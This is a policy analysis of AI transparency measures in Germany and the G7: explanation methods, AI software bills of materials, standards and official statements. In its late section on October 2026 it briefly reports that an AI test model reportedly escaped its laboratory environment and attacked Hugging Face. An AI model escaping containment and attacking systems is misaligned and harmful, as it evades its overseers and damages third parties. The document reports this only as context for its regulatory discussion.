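A customer who distrusts a provider's documents might instead use software that explains individual outputs. Post-hoc methods estimate afterwards how much each input feature influenced the result, without changing the model. The BSI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) accepts that such methods are useful for research and for improving models, but doubts their value for assessing systems. Silicon Saxony's summary of the paper, *BSI* (2025), lists among the problems that explanations can disagree and that people can manipulate them.

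Explanation methods can disagree about a decision without any of them being simply wrong. Suppose the hiring tool accepts anyone who has either a certain certificate or an unbroken career, and it rejects a woman who has neither. The tool would have accepted her if she had held the certificate, or if she had not spent two years at home with a child. One method might report the missing certificate as the reason, another the career break, and a third might give both equal weight.

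This ambiguity is a nuisance in research, but it is more serious when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things, which is the "adversarial context" in the BSI paper's title. An employer worried about a discrimination claim can choose the method whose explanation mentions the certificate. Bordt, Finck and their co-authors (2022) argue that this conflict cannot be resolved in realistic applications because post-hoc explanations are too ambiguous, so the methods are unsuitable for the law's transparency aims. Zharova and Zschech, in a 2026 journal article, add that poor explanations can themselves cause harm by leading people to wrong decisions or violating privacy.

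An assessor who relies on such explanations may therefore test the provider's choice of method more than the system. In this example, tests across many applicants are a better way to detect discrimination, because they can show whether the tool rejects people with career breaks more often, regardless of the explanation each applicant receives. But these tests require access to the system or to honest records of its results, which again raises the question of who should be allowed to see them.

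Franke (2025) proposes creating an institution to stand between consumers and credit-scoring companies, and treating explanations as a public good. Such an institution could also examine confidential material for an applicant and tell her what it means for her case. It would need a legal right to the material, since a company with something to hide has little reason to share it voluntarily.

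## How was the paper received, and what followed from it?

The whitepaper attracted little public comment. In a short notice, the website datenrecht.ch thought it unlikely to stay visible for long among the many publications on AI, but credited the BSI with trying to approach the subject from fundamentals. The site also agreed with the paper's warning that transparency can do harm. It did not examine whether the paper's definition would work in practice.

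Citations are scarce too. The G7's 2026 guidance on inventories for AI systems and the 2024 business plan for a German specification on AI transparency both list related documents but omit the whitepaper, although the BSI took part in both projects. One reason may be that the paper imposed no duties, and that same summer companies had to read the AI Act, which imposed many.

In early 2025, Lazar and Müller, who had helped write the whitepaper, presented its idea of "holistic" transparency to data protection specialists. *Exkurs* (Lazar and Müller, 2025) gave a technical account of it in the German journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*, alongside a piece by Ulla Coester on trust. The article is only three pages long, which leaves little room for detailed criteria.

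### The promised criteria

Müller and colleagues ended their conference paper with plans for further work. They wanted to derive concrete criteria and measures from the definition, and to offer guidance to public authorities and to companies that use other firms' AI systems or build them into their own products. They also hoped that transparency criteria would help authorities develop reliable quality seals.

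Since then, the BSI has mostly published on related subjects. It released a whitepaper on explanation methods in January 2025 and one on bias, by Jonas Ditz and Elmar Lichtmeß, in July. The blog datenschutz notizen describes the second as an introduction for developers, providers and operators. Kühn also lists guidance that the BSI wrote with partner agencies, including advice on AI coding assistants and six design principles for systems that use large language models. These publications provide some of the promised guidelines, but they mainly concern how to build and use AI safely. The most detailed lists of what a provider should disclose came from joint projects with other organisations.

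### An ingredients list for AI systems

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of the components in a piece of software. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used code library, a company with good inventories can look up which of its products contain that library. A conventional SBOM leaves out much of what determines an AI system's behaviour, such as the training data, and an SBOM for AI adds this information.

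The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies set out the concept of a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI in June 2025. The BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the aim as better cybersecurity through transparency along the AI supply chain, but only sketches which groups of information an inventory should contain. Experts worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published the resulting "minimum elements" in May 2026. The BSI and Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) jointly led the work. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's agency ANSSI, credits both with negotiating the result.

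The guidance contains 50 elements in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Number of elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, version and digital signature of the inventory |
| System-level properties | 9 | Producer, components, data flow, intended application area |
| Models | 13 | Producer, known limitations, training methods, licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Provenance, sensitivity, statistical properties |
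| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, link to a hardware inventory |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness against manipulation, uptime |

Some elements allow the recipient to check parts of the record. A hash, for example, is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If an employer computes the hash of its copy of a model and it differs from the one in the inventory, the employer has not received the model described there. The author's digital signature similarly shows whether anyone has changed the inventory since the author signed it. Neither check can show that the content was true. A firm can sign a false statement about where its data came from, so these elements only partly address the BSI's worry about pseudo-transparency.

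In the hiring example, the employer would learn from the inventory who made the underlying model, which Article 13 of the AI Act does not expressly require. The producer entry can hold several names, including those of companies that only fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a particular purpose). The model description also covers lineage, such as earlier models that developers fine-tuned or whose outputs they used for training. A properly completed entry would therefore reveal much of the "hidden heritage" that Chae and colleagues found missing from model cards.

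The job applicant would gain far less from the list than the employer's security department would. The working group wrote it to help organisations manage cybersecurity risks, and none of its 50 elements specifically covers how often the tool misjudges older applicants, where she can complain or what happens to her data when the employer retires the tool.

### Voluntary elements and a notable omission

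The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group stresses that the elements are not mandatory and create no new requirements, standards or legislation, although some countries may cover parts of the list in their own laws. It also warns that an inventory is not enough by itself. Organisations have to connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, three specialists welcomed the guidance but wanted improvements. Allan Friedman, who worked on SBOMs in several US government roles, said the document was probably mislabelled, because an element that nobody has to include is a potential element and not a minimum one. The label seems to cause confusion, since ANSSI calls the elements "minimum requirements" in its announcement.

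Daniel Bardenstein of the company Manifest Cyber worried about how easily organisations could put the guidance into practice. The many incomplete records that Erfan and colleagues generated from Hugging Face suggest he is right. Dmitry Raidman of Cybeats estimated that the guidance covers 80 to 90% of what is needed, but said it does not deal adequately with runtime, when a system is operating. For example, a system that relies on an outside service may behave differently when that service changes, even if the system's maker has altered nothing. Both men have built tools that generate such inventories, so they probably have a commercial interest in the idea, and their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

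The working group also considered an element for autonomy, meaning how far a system decides or acts without a human. It recognised that this information could help assess the damage from a compromised system, particularly as AI agents develop, but decided against a separate element. It noted that jurisdictions may handle the matter differently, for instance through safety requirements.

Providers don't have to state a system's permissions directly, which is a serious gap. An attacker who takes over a tool that drafts replies can usually do less harm than one who takes over an agent with permission to make payments, but the inventories of the two systems could look much alike. The element on data flow does cover connections to outside services and the protocols that agents use to communicate, so a careful reader could infer some of a system's permissions, but a direct statement would make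 them easier to assess.

### Did the whitepaper influence the G7?

In a talk in Linz in November 2025, Kühn put the whitepaper's definition on his slide about the G7 vision, so at least one BSI official saw the whitepaper and the vision as connected. Both also cover the provider, the supply chain, the origin of data and a system's limitations.

This overlap is weak evidence of influence. The G7 guidance cites the 2025 vision and two texts from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and it builds on the existing idea of an SBOM. Anyone extending an inventory of software components to AI would probably include models, datasets and their producers, even without having read the whitepaper. The BSI may well have brought its thinking on transparency into negotiations it helped lead, but the guidance does not show what the whitepaper contributed.

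### Two attempts to fill in the details

ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, supplies a vocabulary for the information a provider might disclose. BSI Group, the British standards body that shares the German agency's initials, says it applies to any kind of organisation and any application involving an AI system. The German edition, DIN's *Informationstechnologie* (2026), arranges the information on four levels: context, system, model and dataset.

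The BSI's definition requires information about a system's limits but doesn't specify what that includes, whereas the standard has separate system-level entries for functional limitations, recommended uses and excluded uses. The standard also covers dependence on other models at the model level, and bias and data preparation at the dataset level. It uses "context" to mean society and the environment, including working practices and consumers' needs, while the BSI's "ecosystem" mainly concerns the provider and supply chain. The standard also addresses limits on disclosure and includes example templates.

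The second attempt is a German specification, DIN SPEC 91528, published in August 2026. DIN (2024) had planned for three to four months of work after a first meeting on 26 November 2024, so the project took far longer than planned. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) initiated and led it. A consortium open to any interested party wrote the text and did not publish a draft for comment. DIN offers the 78-page document for free.

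Veronika Lazar represented the BSI in the original consortium, which also included people from Deutsche Bank, the testing organisation TÜV AI.Lab and ZITiS, a federal agency that provides IT for the security sector. ZITiS staff had earlier commented on the full whitepaper. Two other members were Sergio Genovesi and Martin Haimerl, who co-wrote the comparison of seven transparency documents. The business plan and the comparison both criticise differing definitions, and the plan names several of the same documents. That study may therefore have influenced the project more than the whitepaper did.

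In *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems*, Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena and colleagues (2026) describe transparency as providing appropriate information so that people can understand the relevant parts of a system and make informed decisions about using it. This is close to the BSI's definition, but they also address explainability as a related aspect of transparency. Matthias Heck, who co-wrote the BSI's conference paper, is listed as an author. Under DIN's rules, the foreword names only members who voted for publication, so the BSI presumably supported the result. Lazar and Genovesi are not listed, but this is weak evidence that they opposed it, because they may have left the project or handed over to a colleague.

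The specification gives its users a method for working out what to disclose. DIN organises it around eight guiding questions:

- What content?
- Why?
- Which impact?
- Who provides the information?
- Who receives it?
- How?
- At which stage of the life cycle?
- In which context?

The firm selling the hiring tool could use these questions to plan how it discloses error rates for older applicants. The employer needs the figures to decide whether to buy the tool. The firm has to supply them, and a manual would be a suitable place. It should provide them before the sale and again after any update that might change them. For the applicant, the same questions would probably lead to a shorter notice in plain language. The BSI's definition requires information for both the employer and the applicant but does not guide the firm through these decisions.

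The specification also goes through Article 13 of the AI Act and includes a skin-diagnosis app among its examples. It is more practical than the whitepaper, but its usefulness depends on how honestly a firm answers the questions.

### The label

Germany still appears to have no official transparency label for AI systems, more than two years after the BSI suggested one. The closest thing in the new specification is an application scenario showing how a company could use the method to compile important information for users into a "trustworthiness label", but this does not set up an official scheme. The labels that the AI Act requires on deepfakes show that AI made or altered something, not whether a provider has been open about its system.

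### What German officials said in October 2026

BSI president Claudia Plattner has since called for regulation that goes beyond voluntary commitments. In October 2026 she told *Der Spiegel* that all the large AI companies, American and Chinese, give far too little attention to the security of their systems, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*. She wanted regulation to start from technical questions: what kind of AI it is, who owns it, who commissioned it and what it may do. She also called for a body to check compliance, and warned companies that they could face questions of liability if they failed to prevent uncontrolled attacks by their systems.

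Plattner was responding to a series of security incidents involving AI agents. Hesse (2026) writes in *Bundesregierung* that the BSI had examined one from July 2026, in which an OpenAI test model reportedly left a laboratory environment and attacked Hugging Face.

Plattner's question about ownership fits the whitepaper's interest in the provider, but the whitepaper leaves stakeholders to weigh the information they receive, while she wants someone to enforce rules. If an unknown agent attacks a company's servers, the company needs to identify the agent and its owner during the attack. Ordinary documentation, such as a description on the owner's website, is of little use until then. Her last question, about what an AI may do, concerns the kind of information that the G7 group decided not to list separately.

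Hesse reports that the federal government intends to expand the German AI Safety and Security Institute, which is to evaluate powerful AI independently, and to develop common security standards and reliable test methods. These plans could help with checking. So far, the BSI has limited access to powerful AI systems. It is in contact with Anthropic about the company's Mythos model but has not tested the model.

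The government has been less demanding about software that it buys. *Vibe-Coding im Amt* (Krempl, 2026) describes its answer to questions from the AfD parliamentary group about code written with AI. The standard contract terms for federal IT purchases, known as EVB-IT, currently do not specifically require contractors to disclose whether they used an AI assistant or how much of the code it wrote. The digital ministry argues that the quality of the finished software matters, not the tool. It points to safeguards at ITZBund, a federal IT service provider, which scans source code for known vulnerabilities, tests how it works and reviews it regularly. ITZBund also adds contract clauses for sensitive software.

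The ministry has a point, since a security hole is equally dangerous whether a person or a machine wrote it, and merely knowing that a contractor used AI would not help the buyer find it. But the whitepaper's argument about inherited risks supports recording which model wrote which code. If researchers found that a model tended to produce a particular flaw, an authority with that record could quickly find the programs at risk. A scan for known vulnerabilities might miss a new flaw in custom-made software.

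According to Krempl, the government also says it knows of no security hole in federal software that demonstrably came from AI-generated code. This is weak reassurance, because without a record of which code AI wrote, officials often could not trace a hole to AI even after finding it.
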